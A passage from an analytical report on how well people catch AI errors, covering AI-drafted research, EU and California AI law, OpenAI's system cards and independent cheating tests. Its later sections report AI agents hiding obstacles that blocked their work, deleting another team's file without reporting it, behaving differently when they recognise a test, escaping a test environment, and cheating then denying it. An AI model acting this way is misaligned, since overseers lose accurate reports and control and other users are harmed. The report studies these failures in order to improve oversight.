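Here |Ψ⟩ is the system's state, each δ/δσ represents a small step forward at one point, and the square brackets give the difference between the two orders.

The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim showed in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that this tests whether the rule is local, meaning that it is built from quantities at single points, not whether it is linear.

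| Rule for how the system changes | GPT-5's test | Compatible with relativity, on Oppenheim's account |
|---|---|---|
| Local and linear | Passes | Yes |
| Nonlocal and linear | Fails | No |
| Local and nonlinear | Passes | No |
| Nonlocal and nonlinear | Fails | No |

The test gives the wrong answer in the third row, which includes the best-known nonlinear theory. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski identified the problem with such theories about 35 years ago. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one of two entangled particles, so that measuring one affects what can be predicted about the other. Suppose also that the rule governing Bob's particle depends on its average spin. That average is zero until Alice measures her particle. If she finds "up", it becomes −1, and the rule changes instantly, however far apart the particles are. GPT-5's test leaves out measurements like Alice's, so it cannot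 detect this effect.

#### Who checked it

In a companion article, Hsu describes using separate AI models to propose and verify each step, with GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max all helping to find errors. The journal's reviewers then accepted the paper. The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* reports Hsu's warning that even experts can miss an AI model's mistakes.

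Oppenheim missed the error at first too. His blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025) originally criticised the paper as unnecessary and said he had no reason to think it was wrong. He found the error on closer inspection and added it to the post. He also asked three leading models of the time to review the paper, and none identified the error without explicit prompting.

In a comment under the post, Hsu suggested that the new conditions might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. But *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026) also found mistakes in the central argument. It concludes that a nonlinear theory that passes the test keeps the same form for all observers, as relativity requires, even though it breaks causality. Oppenheim, by contrast, holds that such a theory can pass and still conflict with relativity. *A relativistic gravitisation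 of quantum theory?* (November 2026) described Hsu's analysis as rebutted.

The paper contained a clue to its error, because its test passed a theory that Gisin and Polchinski had already shown to conflict with relativity. To use that clue, a reviewer had to know their result, understand why it applied and doubt a calculation that looked competent. Looking up a title would not have revealed the error. The case fits prediction 7, that even alert reviewers with ample time will miss more errors in hard cases, though one paper cannot show how often that happens.

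### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with help from Maven, a military system from Palantir that uses AI. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

The role of AI in that strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, and that a person makes the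 final decision. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had longer than that to check each one. Planners may have selected many of the targets long before the war, and fifty teams working in parallel would have had more than an hour for each target.

The reported causes also point to different failures of review. If the intelligence was out of date, the proposed target might have matched the file however long a reviewer spent checking. Only newer evidence, such as a recent photograph, would have exposed the error. If officers ignored a warning, someone had already noticed a problem and the failure came afterwards. Volume would be to blame if reviewers had the evidence they needed but were too rushed to look at it, or if the pace kept a warning from reaching the person who could stop the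 strike.

The Pentagon has not published how many people checked the Minab target, what they saw or how long they had, so the case cannot yet show that volume weakened the review. It does show that a terrible error can happen even when the stakes are extreme. The airline observations are better evidence about workload, because Berman and Dismukes describe a busy crew omitting a safety call close to the ground.

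### Why counting cases is misleading

Thousands of known citation failures and one physics paper might suggest that review fails far more often on easy checks than on hard ones. But the number of known cases also depends on how easy the errors are to discover:

known cases = missed errors × share that someone later finds and reports

Suppose reviewers miss 1,000 invented citations and 5,000 subtle reasoning errors. If people later discover half of the invented citations but only 1% of the reasoning errors, the public record will contain 500 citation failures and 50 reasoning failures. Citation failures will look ten times as common as reasoning failures, even though reviewers missed five times as many reasoning errors.

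Hicks writes that anyone with a search engine can show that a court decision does not exist, but that someone must read a real decision carefully to discover that it does not support the lawyer's point. Hicks adds that spotting a concession that harms the client may take a lawyer who knows the case. Zhao and colleagues likewise describe invented titles as the most detectable form of faulty citation, and think that real references cited for claims they don't support are more common.

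*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which lawyers revised a brief with AI and did not check its citations. After their opponents objected to invented quotations, the lawyers filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, which are harder to detect. If lawyers elsewhere fix only the errors that a simple search can find, the number of known failures could fall without briefs becoming much more reliable.

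#### Searching for the harder errors

A systematic search finds many more errors than the public record contains. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and faulty calculations. It flagged an average of 5.9 mistakes per NeurIPS 2025 paper. Experts examined 316 flagged mistakes from 60 papers across the whole sample and confirmed 83% of them.

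If that rate holds for NeurIPS 2025, the average paper had about 4.9 real mistakes that the checker could find. GPTZero found about 0.02 invented references per paper at the same conference, so the other mistakes were more than 200 times as common. The true number of mistakes per paper may be higher, because the checker found only 60% of the mistakes that researchers planted in a separate test.

All of these papers had passed peer review. Most of the mistakes in them were minor, and some were easy to check, such as a reference to the wrong table. But 54% of all flagged mistakes involved mathematics, and 31% of the NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2025 had at least one mistake that the checker considered potentially substantive.

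This does not prove that review fails more often on hard AI outputs than on routine ones. People probably made many of the mistakes, since the checker flagged an average of 3.8 per paper at NeurIPS 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Papers also have many more places where a mathematical or factual mistake could occur than where a reference could be invented, and Bianchi and colleagues did not measure how many mistakes reviewers had already caught. Their results show how many errors can remain unknown when nobody searches for them, but do not give a miss rate for either mistakes or invented references.

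Publicity also affects which hard errors people find. OpenAI executives had promoted Hsu's paper as a milestone, which brought it to the attention of physicists who could judge it. A similar error in an obscure paper might go unnoticed. Likewise, a strike on a wrong target that kills children draws an investigation that a strike on an empty building might not.

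## Where evaluations and rules direct scrutiny

Laws determine which AI systems need a human overseer, and safety tests determine which failures developers look for before release. The documents support the complaint that hardly anyone tests the human reviewers. They don't support the broader complaint that much of this scrutiny may be in the wrong place because reviewers miss the most errors in routine work while lawmakers and AI companies look mainly for rare disasters.

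### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes systems as high-risk mainly by their use. Langer and colleagues list hiring, credit scoring, education, public administration and medicine among the fields it covers. Many decisions in these fields are routine and numerous, so the Act does cover high-volume work. For example, a recruiter who uses AI to rank 2,000 applicants has more in common with the clinic reviewer than with the biologist.

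The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk system (broadly, the company that develops it) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

Article 14 mentions automation bias, but awareness is a weak remedy if, as Parasuraman and Manzey concluded, instructions do not prevent the bias. The article sets no minimum time per case, no limit on the number of cases and no share of errors that overseers must catch. It does require oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and "context of use", which a regulator could take to include workload. But a provider might try to comply by putting a warning about automation bias on the recruiter's screen.

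The strictest rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Requiring separate checks matters because the Sydney nurses who were supposed to check drugs independently nearly always told each other what to expect. But EU or national law can waive the two-person rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are probably among the main uses of such systems.

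Hallsworth argues in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that the EU AI Act ignores whether overseers will have the necessary skills, attention or motivation. This is wrong about skills, because Article 26(2) requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to choose overseers with competence, training and authority, as the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains. Hallsworth has a better case on attention, since a fully trained doctor may still have only 36 seconds for each draft.

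The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already provides some protection against token review. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* notes that regulators do not accept a token human check as enough to avoid this rule. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data. An arrangement like Cigna's, with 1.2 seconds per claim, would be hard to defend under that standard. But the rule does not cover decisions with only minor effects, however many an organisation makes.

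#### Exemptions for procedural and preparatory tasks

A system in a high-risk field can escape the classification if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence decisions. Under Article 6(3), in the European Commission's *Article 6*, it must also do one of four things:

1. perform a narrow procedural task;
2. improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
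3. detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's completed assessment unless there is "proper human review";
4. prepare for an assessment in one of the high-risk fields.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption.

According to the law firm Freshfields, the examples of narrow procedural tasks in the Commission's guidelines include sorting documents into categories and turning unstructured data into structured data. These are typical routine tasks, and a system that qualifies does not have to meet Article 14's requirements.

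The exemption makes sense, because it would be wasteful to demand the same oversight for a tool that sorts job applications by language as for one that ranks the applicants. But small risks can add up. If a tool sorts two million benefit applications a year and sends 0.1% of them to the wrong department, 2,000 people may be paid late, although the risk to any one applicant is tiny. Article 6(3) does not specify whether the provider should consider the risk per document or the total.

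A strict regulator could reply that a tool with such effects influences decisions and so does not qualify. But the provider judges this first, before the system goes on sale, when it may not know how many documents its customers will process or what happens to those the system misplaces.

Another weakness of the exemption for detecting patterns is that it partly depends on human review working. For example, a system might compare a teacher's finished grades with earlier ones and propose corrections. If the teacher approves them out of habit, the system is changing grades without the review that justified exempting it.

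The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* may limit some of these problems. Freshfields reports that where several AI agents work together, a component can stay outside the high-risk rules only if it is truly separable and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. Article 6 required the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but they were still a draft that summer, with consultation open until 23 July.

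#### When the rules apply

The oversight requirements do not yet bind anyone, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Cooley, another law firm, reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

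One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the Act. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, so the committees writing the others can still influence what Article 14 means in practice. If a standard on oversight requires only a stop button and a training record, companies will have little reason to measure how many errors their reviewers catch, but they will have to measure this if it requires the kind of performance test that Langer and colleagues describe.

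### California's definition of catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with extremely large amounts of computation, and the largest of these developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

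The incident must also be one of three listed kinds. The first is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

The phrase "single incident" excludes most harm from routine errors, however large the total. If 60 patients at 60 clinics died because reviewers had approved wrong doses, the definition would not cover their deaths, since they were separate incidents and a wrong dose is not on the list. It also would not cover a million billing errors that cost $2,000 each, or $2 billion in total.

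California already has other ways to address such harm. Patients can sue for malpractice, medical boards can discipline doctors, and courts have fined lawyers for invented citations. SB 53 adds rules for dangers that these older remedies handle poorly. But malpractice suits and fines depend on someone discovering the error, and routine errors can go unnoticed for a long time.

The law also contains little about the quality of human oversight. If a person approves every step of an AI agent's attack on a computer network without reading any of them, it is unclear whether the agent acted without "meaningful" oversight.

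### What OpenAI tests

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tracks and what safeguards they require. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI tracks a type of capability if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These criteria leave out small errors that build up slowly and could be corrected.

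The framework's three tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI still used them in November 2026, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI rated both models "Critical", the top level, for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical capabilities. It also rated Astra "High" for self-improvement.

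OpenAI's system cards, which describe the safety tests on each new model, cover much more than the framework does. The table below sorts the main tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026).

| Subject | Tests |
|---|---|
| Rare, severe dangers | The framework's three categories; attempts to get round the model's safeguards; pretending to be aligned; evading monitors |
| Difficult capabilities | Hard hacking problems, with bait that the model should leave alone |
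| Ordinary work | Health questions; false statements in cases that users flagged; deception about coding work; a broken search tool; behaviour in realistic workplaces; a simulation of requests from OpenAI's own staff to its coding agent |

These groups overlap. OpenAI tests difficult capabilities largely because they could be dangerous, so the hacking problems could also go in the first row.

The tests of ordinary work fill about 12 of the 64 pages before the card's assessment of the framework's categories. Tests of how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning fill another 28. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, since a long section may describe a test that took little work, but 12 pages is too many to say that the card simply neglects ordinary work.

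#### False statements

One of the ordinary-work tests measures false statements in cases that users flagged. Like other user feedback, it therefore leaves out errors that people do not notice.

OpenAI's main figure for false statements also changed on launch day. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra announcement and found that the model's listed hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2%, and that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the figures would be its best estimate of how the available model performed. If these rates applied directly to a company's work, the change for Astra would lower the expected false outputs per 10,000 from 420 to 200, and a manager might reasonably plan a different amount of review.

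#### Obstacles that a model does not mention

Some of OpenAI's tests examine the information that a reviewer depends on. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three files and one is missing. If the agent summarises the other two and reports that it has finished without mentioning the missing file, the summary may look complete, and the user has to count the files to discover the problem.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. A clinic that built its own tool on either model would probably have to write similar instructions itself.

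OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on an everyday fault that the company calls "blocker deception". OpenAI looked for this fault, found that it had become more common, published the result and acted on it. This is strong evidence that developers test for more than disasters.

The tests may still understate the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was in a test, and a model that behaves better in tests than in real work will omit more in real work than its scores suggest. Mowshowitz argues that scores that stay level are therefore a bad sign, because tests become more misleading as models improve. In September, OpenAI added a caution to the GPT-6 Astra card that it does not regard an absence of observed failures as proof of reliability across settings.

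### Gray Swan's tracker

Developers produce most of the public data on the safety of their own models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an independent record of its own tests. One of the 17 tests measures how often agents cheat on what the company calls "ordinary tasks".

In the tests that Faisal (2026) describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, each model attempts 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

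A reviewer who checked only whether there was more space would have approved the result. The case resembles the fruit-fly analysis that gave nearly the right number by the wrong method, but here the damage was immediate.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Even the lowest rate is higher than the invented clinic's 0.5% error rate. But Gray Swan presumably chose scenarios that made cheating possible and more likely than usual, so the rates in everyday use may be much lower, and the models' ranking is more informative than the percentages.

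The tracker also contains some evidence about where scrutiny goes. In early December it had results for 54 models on help with chemical and biological weapons, but only 20 on cheating. It listed 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI recommends for the hardest projects, and 9 for GPT-6.2 Sol, which it recommends for everyday work. The cheating test may be newer or more expensive to run, so these counts are only weak evidence.

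Gray Swan files the cheating test under loss of control, one of its four catastrophic risks. The reasoning appears in the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. On this view, testing a model on ordinary work is partly a way to test for catastrophic risks, so the two kinds of testing do not simply compete for attention.

### Does anyone test the reviewer?

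No heading in the GPT-6 Astra card's sections on safety, alignment and monitoring describes a test of how many errors a human reviewer catches. The monitoring tests measure whether a monitor can detect bad behaviour from the model's written reasoning, but the monitor is generally another AI model. The deception tests measure whether users receive the information they need, but not whether a user who has already approved 200 outputs that day would read it.

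Gray Swan's risk area for interaction between people and AI includes tests for flattery and manipulative design. These tests also measure the model's behavior.

Anthropic has come closer, because its trial with planted dangerous commands measured the people who approved them. So a company can run such a test when it has a practical reason to want the answer.

Without reviewer tests, a comparison between models can be misleading. Suppose one model is wrong in 0.8% of outputs, but its errors are so plausible that reviewers miss 80% of them. Another is wrong in 2%, but its errors are easier to spot and reviewers miss 30%. In 10,000 outputs, reviewers would miss 64 errors from the first model and 60 from the second. A buyer who saw only the model tests would choose the first model and let slightly more errors through.

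### The misallocation argument

The argument that scrutiny is in the wrong place has four premises:

1. Routine work contains many errors that reviewers miss.
2. Together, these errors do a lot of harm.
3. More scrutiny of routine work would reduce that harm.
4. Lawmakers and developers direct most of their scrutiny elsewhere.

Even if all of these are true, moving effort into routine work would be justified only if that effort would prevent more harm there than it does now. A million pounds spent on checking patient messages might do a lot of good but still less than a million spent on keeping AI out of biological weapons programmes.

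#### Are there many missed errors?

The evidence is good in a few fields, such as invented references in research papers. For most routine work, nobody has published a count.

Better models may also reduce the number of missed errors even if reviewers become less attentive. As a rough illustration, suppose Fortune's later figures, 9.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2% for GPT-6 Astra, were error rates in a routine task. Suppose also that reviewers missed 50% of the older model's errors but 70% of the newer model's, because these were rarer. Missed errors would still fall from 470 to 140 per 10,000 outputs. The total would rise only if the organisation produced more than about 3.4 times as many outputs, which could well happen where AI makes outputs much cheaper.

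#### Do they do much harm?

This is the weakest premise, because few organisations record how severe the missed errors are. Without that information, people can cite the same error counts to argue either that routine errors do enormous harm or that they are mostly a nuisance.

The premise is more convincing for some kinds of routine work, such as prescriptions, benefit payments and changes to live software, than for routine work in general. A regulator could act on that narrower version without deciding whether the premise holds for all routine work taken together.

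#### Would more scrutiny help?

That depends on the kind of scrutiny. OpenAI's omission tests are an encouraging example, because they led to instructions that reduced the fault they tested for. An improvement to a model also reaches all its users at once, even those who aren't paying attention.

Requiring more human checks is less promising. At the Sydney hospital, doses with a required second check had about as many errors as doses without one. Hallsworth warns that people can have too much to verify, or so little to do that they stop paying attention. Hallsworth also cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers that linked a high degree of AI oversight to 12% more mental fatigue. Doubling the number of required checks could therefore make each check less effective.

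Hallsworth also mentions a paper on what it calls the "Human-AI contracting paradox", which suggests that paying someone to supervise an AI system becomes more expensive as the system becomes more accurate. Employers could then find the most accurate systems hardest to supervise well.

#### Is the scrutiny elsewhere?

Some evaluations and rules do cover routine work. The fields the EU classes as high-risk include many routine decisions, and OpenAI and Gray Swan both test ordinary work. SB 53 and the Preparedness Framework cover only extreme harm, but they were designed for that purpose.

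There is much better support for the narrower claim that evaluations and rules pay little attention to how well reviewers perform. Developers test how the model contributes to failures far more than how the reviewer does, and Article 14 requires human oversight without setting a level of performance for it. The available evidence suggests that the problem is more a habit of assuming reviewers will catch what the tests miss than a choice to focus on disasters over routine work.

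### Disasters that cannot be undone

Rare disasters may deserve most of the attention even if routine errors are far more common. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the same sum could reduce either routine errors or the yearly chance of a disaster by 1% of its current level. If routine errors cost $500 million a year, reducing them saves $5 million a year. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, reducing that chance saves an average of $10 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the saving is only $1 million, and the money is better spent on routine work.

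Nobody knows the probability to within a factor of ten, so the calculation can't settle the matter. But irreversibility strengthens the case for caution, because an organisation that has spent too little on routine errors can see its losses and spend more next year, while after a large enough disaster it may have no chance to adjust.

The danger has also appeared in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same month that the UK AI Security Institute had tested five leading models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.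 *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes a UK evaluation that also found agents taking unauthorised actions online.

These incidents justify extensive testing for severe dangers, but reviewers need testing too, because a dangerous action may reach them in the middle of routine work. A developer who has approved 97% of an agent's requests this month sees a harmful request in the same box, with the same button, as a request to list the files in a folder. If human approval is one of the safeguards against a disaster, the probability of that disaster depends partly on how often reviewers miss dangerous actions under ordinary conditions.

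### Separate tests for models and reviewers

A developer could object that testing reviewers is someone else's job. A company can test a model under controlled conditions thousands of times before release. But OpenAI cannot test reviewers in every clinic that uses its models, and their performance depends on the workplace, including how many drafts arrive, how long the reviewer has, what else they must do, and whether anyone tells them about the errors they miss.

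This is a fair defence of the system cards, and it would be a good one of the whole arrangement if the clinics did the testing, but the rules give them little reason to. Article 26(2) requires suitable overseers, and a clinic can show that it has appointed a qualified doctor without knowing how many errors that doctor misses. The World Economic Forum article proposes that rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system, not just the presence of a reviewer.

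Developers know which errors their models tend to make, so they could also test how often typical users notice those errors when working at a realistic pace. The results would not apply exactly to any one clinic, but they would be a better starting point than assuming that doctors will notice.

### Small errors and later correction

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offers a reason to worry less about routine errors. In a 2021 blog post, *Low-stakes alignment*, he considers situations where no small number of decisions matters much. The system's average behavior matters instead, over a period much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain it. If the system handles a new kind of case badly, the damage is small, and further training makes the same error less likely.

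A simplified version of the reasoning puts a limit on the damage from any one fault:

damage from a fault ≤ number of decisions before correction × greatest harm per decision

If a model gives patients the wrong opening time in 500 replies before the developer fixes the fault, and each error wastes at most ten minutes, the total loss is at most 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours. That is a nuisance, and the developer can contain it without having foreseen the error. If the request concerns a bioweapon, one wrong decision can do so much harm that fixing the fault afterwards is no help.

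Christiano used the low-stakes case to separate the problem of giving an AI system a good objective from the problem of preventing a single catastrophic failure. His argument does not imply that small errors correct themselves, because training improves the system only if someone, or some other process, can tell good decisions from bad ones. It is uncertain whether people reviewing routine work can do this.

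#### When nobody notices

If reviewers miss an error and nobody else finds it, the number of decisions before correction has no upper limit. The backlog of errors that are still doing harm depends on how long they last:

uncorrected errors = missed errors per day × average days until correction

Suppose the invented clinic handles 300 drafts a day, 0.5% of them contain an error, and reviewers miss 60% of those errors. The clinic then sends 0.9 wrong replies a day on average. If patients usually spot an error within two days, about two errors are undiscovered at any time. If patients take 60 days, 54 are undiscovered. If nobody ever finds them, about 225 accumulate in a year of 250 working days.

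How well outputs can be checked depends heavily on the field of work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes software as an exception because programs can verify outputs and errors surface quickly. Legal work needs a qualified person to check it, and a long-term plan may have no correct answer to compare it with. Christiano's reasoning should therefore apply better to code with thorough tests than to legal drafts, although the hidden defects in the coding experiment show that passing a test is not always enough.

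#### When approval trains the system

Some developers use people's reactions to improve their models. If a clinic reviewer approves a wrong dose and the developer treats the approval as a sign of quality, training makes the error more likely. Feedback then increases errors over time instead of correcting them, at least for errors that reviewers usually miss. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, such training had a related effect, making wrong answers more convincing.

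#### When errors spread or build on each other

A fault in a widely used model can affect thousands of offices on the same day, whereas a clerk's bad habit affects only one. Even if someone corrects the fault within a week, it can affect many decisions before then. In the opening-times example, if 1,000 clinics each made the same error 50 times a day, they would send 350,000 wrong replies in seven days and waste up to 58,000 hours.

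Errors can also carry over into later work. Reid and colleagues note that early errors compound in long tasks when there is no way to check each step. A wrong allergy in a patient's record may influence every later prescription, and an invented reference may pass from one paper to the next. Correcting the original error does not correct the work already based on it.

#### When people lose the ability to correct

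Delaying better review does further harm if, as Bainbridge warned, people lose skills they no longer practise. A clinic that waits five years, assuming it can fix problems as they appear, may by then have fewer doctors who can recognise them.

#### When a routine output has high stakes

Most of the clinic's replies are low-stakes, but a few concern doses or urgent symptoms, where a single error can do permanent harm. These arrive in the same queue as questions about opening times, so an organisation that relies on Christiano's reasoning would first have to separate them from the low-stakes replies.

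## Trials and models of better checking

An organisation can try to keep its reviewers alert, give them less to check, add a second reviewer, or reward them for finding errors. Sorting work by risk has the best evidence, from a breast cancer screening trial of more than 100,000 women. Most other remedies rest on small experiments or mathematical models, and some have had no trial.

### Keeping reviewers alert

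A seeded error is a known error placed among real items to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Airports use seeded errors at high volume. Software adds an image of a weapon to an X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test. The airport then knows how many test weapons each screener misses, but not whether the tests help screeners find real weapons, because nobody can count the real ones that get through.

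The low-prevalence effect suggests that seeding drafts with errors would help somewhat, because it makes errors less rare. In the invented clinic, 300 drafts a day contain about 1.5 errors. Adding six seeded drafts a day would raise the error rate from 0.5% to about 2.5% and take the reviewer less than four minutes. In Wolfe's experiment, the miss rate fell by 14 percentage points when prevalence rose from 1% to 10%. If the clinic reviewer's miss rate followed the same slope, it would fall from 60% to about 50%, and the reviewer would catch about 36 more real errors a year for 15 hours of extra work.

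This is a rough extrapolation, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger. Seeding is more dependable for measuring how often the reviewer misses errors. In a month of 21 working days, the reviewer would see 126 seeded errors, enough to estimate a miss rate of 60% to within about nine percentage points. This takes far less work than auditing accepted drafts.

Besides keeping approved seeds away from patients, the clinic must make its seeds resemble the AI's own errors, or reviewers may learn to recognise only the seeds. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, suggest two ways to make seeds. Altering good outputs can easily produce many seeds, but they can look artificial. Reusing the AI's past errors is more realistic, but the supply is limited and includes only errors that somebody noticed.

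Mitchell and colleagues would treat missed planted errors as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining. They would also look for reviewers who spend less time on each item while approving as many as before. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less useful once people try to improve their score on it. A reviewer whose manager tracks the time per draft could leave each draft open for longer.

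#### Short bursts of practice

Wolfe's team tested another remedy in 2007. Volunteers searched for rare targets without feedback, except during occasional short bursts when targets were common and they got full feedback. The bursts helped them stay more willing to report a target when targets became rare again. This also produces more false alarms, so the method suits work where a missed error is much worse than an unnecessary correction.

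A clinic could spend the first six minutes of each session on ten practice drafts, half of them wrong. The coding experiment gives some further support, because participants fixed more silent defects after seeing their first results. Neither experiment ran long enough to show whether the benefit lasts through months of daily practice.

#### Judging first

A reviewer who records an opinion before seeing the AI's answer should be less likely to adopt a wrong answer from the AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people agreed with an AI more often when they saw its decision before forming their own. But in the heart-sound trial, participants who judged first did worse once the AI began to fail, because they abandoned correct answers.

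The rule also takes a lot of time to follow when the AI's output is a document. A doctor who had to write each reply before reading the draft would save no time by using AI. Asking the doctor to give only the main judgement first, such as the right dose or whether the symptoms are urgent, would be quicker. Reviewers may resist even that. Mitchell and colleagues report early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

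### Lighter review for low-risk items

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or a system in which AI software scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains.

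Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises.

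| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers missed at screening | 19.5% | 26.2% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group. If every scan in the other group had two readings, scans in the AI group had about 1.1 on average.

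The researchers decided in advance to accept an increase in interval cancers of up to 20%. The plausible range ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so the AI system met that limit, but the trial does not rule out a modest rise. The lower share of missed cancers also calls for caution, because screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers might never have made the women ill. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

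MASAI is good evidence that an organisation can safely give low-risk items less human attention. It does not isolate the effect of doing so, because the software also marked suspicious areas on the scans, so the trial compared one or two radiologists with AI help to two without it. In AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, Kristina Lång, one of the researchers, said the team would run the same software on the control group's scans. They could then compare how radiologists performed on low-risk and high-risk scans with and without AI.

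Risk scores also tend to direct the second reader towards cancers that the first would find anyway. In *Performance across different versions*, a retrospective study, an older version of one AI model gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but only 45% of interval cancers. Under a rule like MASAI's, more than half of those interval cancers would have had only one reader. Some were probably invisible at the time, so a second reader would not have found them.

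At least one radiologist still read each woman's scan in the trial, so the results do not support a clinic sending low-risk drafts to patients without any review. They may not apply to the biologist's work either. Sánchez found good evidence that AI helps doctors detect things in images, but only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. In that trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it 74%, and the model alone 92%.

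### Fixed rules for mechanical errors

Ordinary software can check some properties of an AI output without human judgement. In the clinic, a program could compare the dose in each draft with the dose in the record and block any draft where they differ. It would catch 5 milligrams written in place of 0.5 as reliably on the ten-thousandth draft as on the first, whereas a human reviewer would be more likely to miss the error once checking had become a habit.

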